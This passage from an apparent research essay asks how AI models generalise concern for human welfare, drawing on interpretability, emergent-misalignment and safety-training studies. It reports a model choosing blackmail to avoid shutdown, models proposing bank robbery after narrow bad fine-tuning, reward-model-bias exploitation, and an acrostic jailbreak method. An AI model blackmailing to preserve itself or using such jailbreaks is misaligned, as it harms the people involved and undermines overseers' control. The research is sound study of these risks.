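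The bottom row shows the outcome the argument predicts. But concern spreads almost as well at a cosine of 0.5 as at 0.95, because all 12 examples reinforce the shared part while each private part appears in only one. Concern for the untrained kinds stays above one half as long as the cosine is above 1/13, or about 0.08. So the worry applies to a concept with almost no shared part, or to training that covers very few kinds of harm.

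A shared part also spreads indifference to new kinds of harm. Suppose the examples, perhaps from a debt collector's call centre, reward the model for protecting people from six kinds of harm and for ignoring the other six. The same method gives the eight untrained kinds a concern of 0.50 at a cosine of 0.95, and 0.46 at a cosine of 0.5. New cases get roughly the average of what the model learned in training, however unified the concept is. Real training changes many layers at once rather than a single vector, so these figures only indicate what to expect in a very simple case.

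### Adding up the fragments

Concern might not need a common component, because later layers can combine many separate ones. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests. They used a tool related to the SAE that also estimates how features in one layer affect features in later layers. In one test, they asked the model for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed.

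Across many prompts, researchers found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, which fired mostly on the ordinary text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. These fed into features for harmful requests in general, which fired mostly in conversations with a user and led to refusal. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them. If so, a concept can be scattered in an earlier layer and unified in a later one, and a researcher who tested only the earlier layer would reach the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves.

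On this account, competent concern requires training to connect enough of the fragments. If the 20 kinds of harm are equally common and training connects 12, the AI responds in 60% of cases. If instead the frequency of the *k*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k*, and training connects the 12 most common, the AI responds in 86%. The remaining 14% would be unusual harms, which developers are also least likely to test.

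Connecting a fragment helps only if that fragment activates. In another of the Haiku experiments, a jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. The model spelled out the word letter by letter without representing the whole word internally, and began to give instructions before it stopped. It had features for dangerous requests, but they did not activate until the word appeared in its own reply.

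An experiment with an unrelated goal shows how a model can rely on different connections in cases it has practised and cases it hasn't. Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then rewarded it for catering to some of these biases, and it also began catering to others it had never practised, for instance by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for reward-model biases, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

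One of the practised biases was putting chocolate in recipes, and features for ordinary ingredients such as herbs promoted "chocolate" directly, more strongly than the features for reward-model biases did. An AI's concern for people could have the same structure, with direct connections for the harms it saw in training and a shared component for all other harms. Its concern would then seem equally reliable on familiar cases whether or not the shared component worked. The documents also grouped all the biases together, which probably helped the behaviour spread.

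### Recognising harm without caring

A unified concept doesn't guarantee concern either. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning in a blackmail test like the one used with the emotion vectors. The model wrote that using the executive's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead, because being shut down would end its ability to serve its assigned goal. Written reasoning may not match the computation behind a decision, but this model could evidently identify its action as blackmail, so a better concept of blackmail would probably not have stopped it.

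A model may even have a unified mechanism for causing harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports experiments that removed selected weights from language models. Generating harmful content depended on a compact set of weights that was largely separate from the models' harmless abilities. The same weights were involved in many types of harm, but their role was to produce harmful text, so a model could have a general concept of what harms people without being concerned for them.

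### How bad behaviour spreads

Some of the best evidence that training on a few cases can change behaviour in many others comes from models trained to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

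*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not cause this. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that training was strengthening something the model already represented.

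To find it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared how strongly each feature fired before and after the bad training. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that best controlled misaligned behaviour. The strongest of these fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the others were about sarcasm.

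Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, so their other habits also appear on other subjects. If this is right, insecure code and bank robbery are linked by a type of speaker. The model would still need to know what is harmful in each subject, but it could know this separately for each one. Emergent misalignment is therefore weaker evidence for a unified concept of people or welfare than the breadth of the behaviour suggests.

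It is also unclear whether the ten features are split pieces of a single component for bad characters or related components with separate effects. Their directions were more similar to one another than random directions are, but not identical. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Removing what the ten directions have in common and steering with the remainders would help to distinguish these possibilities.

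The broad misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice cut them to 0.5%. But after more of this training, the version trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The habit of writing insecure code had partly remained after the broad misalignment was reversed, much as the chocolate habit had its own path.

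Bad advice on different subjects also seems to cause misalignment through some of the same parts of a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the separate units within attention blocks, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

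For each copy, they replaced the output of its top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were partly interchangeable as well. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, and the moved outputs had between 59% and 119% of the original heads' average effect on which answers the model preferred. But these tests used only nine prompts, and the medical copy had written all the sample answers used to find the directions. All three kinds of advice also endanger the person who asks, so the heads could be involved in recklessness, malice or how the model treats the user.

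*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training and test questions. This is roughly what one would expect if the cases shared a component but each also had a substantial part of its own.

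### How good behaviour spreads

Training a model to behave well has had more mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of it on different sets of examples.

| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour, averaged over the three tests |
|---|---|
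| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI declining a temptation much like those in the test, but training on these examples produced only a small improvement. Training on close cases also failed to improve results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on advice to users produced the best audit results, although the advice contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas and put the user, not the AI, in the difficult position. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's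 statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19%.

The weak result from close cases could mean that Claude's concepts of harm are scattered, or that training tied its good behaviour to particular situations. The researchers blame most of Claude 4's failures on safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of the model acting through software tools. Much of that training involved a user asking for something harmful, whereas nobody asks the model to harm anyone in the blackmail test.

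To include this in the earlier calculation, suppose every training example also activates a component *r* for "a user is requesting something harmful", and that *s*, *r* and each private part have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. After training on 12 kinds of harm, the model's concern is as follows.

| | A user requests the harm | Nobody requests it |
|---|---|---|
| A trained kind of harm | 1 | 13/25 = 0.52 |
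| A new kind of harm | 24/25 = 0.96 | 12/25 = 0.48 |

Changing the situation reduces concern far more than changing the harm does, even though the harms share a large component. Poor generalisation can therefore show that a concept of welfare is scattered only if the new cases keep the situation the same. Training on more varied situations should help. In one experiment, harmlessness training with tool descriptions and more varied instructions improved the test results faster than training on plain chats alone, although the model never needed the tools.

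Explanations may help for a related reason. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong can mention manipulation, privacy and what happens to the victim, all of which apply to many other cases. When a model writes "this would ruin him" before acting, it also adds those words to the text it reads next. Language could therefore link cases that the model otherwise represents separately. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, but say they can't fully explain why their methods work. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

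Despite these successes, broad generalisation is not routine. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Research on misalignment and research on safety training judge generalisation by different standards, so these findings don't show that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good. The three copies in Haseeb and Tahir's study gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of a larger set of questions outside their training subject, which counts as surprisingly broad misalignment, whereas a safety method that worked on only 35% of new cases would count as a failure.

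### From animals to humans

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) come closest to testing how training affects a model's concern for a kind of being the training left out. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand invented reports and policy documents that portrayed concern for animals as part of competent work. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. Its answers also showed more compassion towards humans, who did not feature in the documents.

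This could mean that the model represents the interests of animals and humans partly in the same way. The wording could also explain it, because the documents repeated general phrases such as "sentient beings", and a model trained on internet text has already learned that humans are sentient. The documents also tied compassion to being a helpful and harmless AI, so training may have changed the character that the model plays. The documents' advantage over question-and-answer training disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. A harder test would be whether training on familiar human cases carries over to beings that people seldom write about with sympathy.

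Studying a model's behavior can show that training changed something many situations share, but this may be a character, a type of request or a phrase. To find out whether it is a concept of welfare, researchers would have to measure the model's representations in the same experiment. They could estimate the cosine similarities between its representations of 20 kinds of harm before training, train it to protect people from 12 of them, and check whether the similarities predict its concern about the other eight. They would have to keep the setting and the assistant's character the same throughout.

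Researchers could then ablate the component that the harms share. If the model stopped protecting people from the eight new kinds of harm but still protected them from the 12 it was trained on, its concern would have generalized through the shared component. The model might instead stop helping the tenant with no heating when researchers remove a component for the assistant's character. Its concern would then depend on its representation of how a good assistant behaves, and it might not need a unified concept of welfare.
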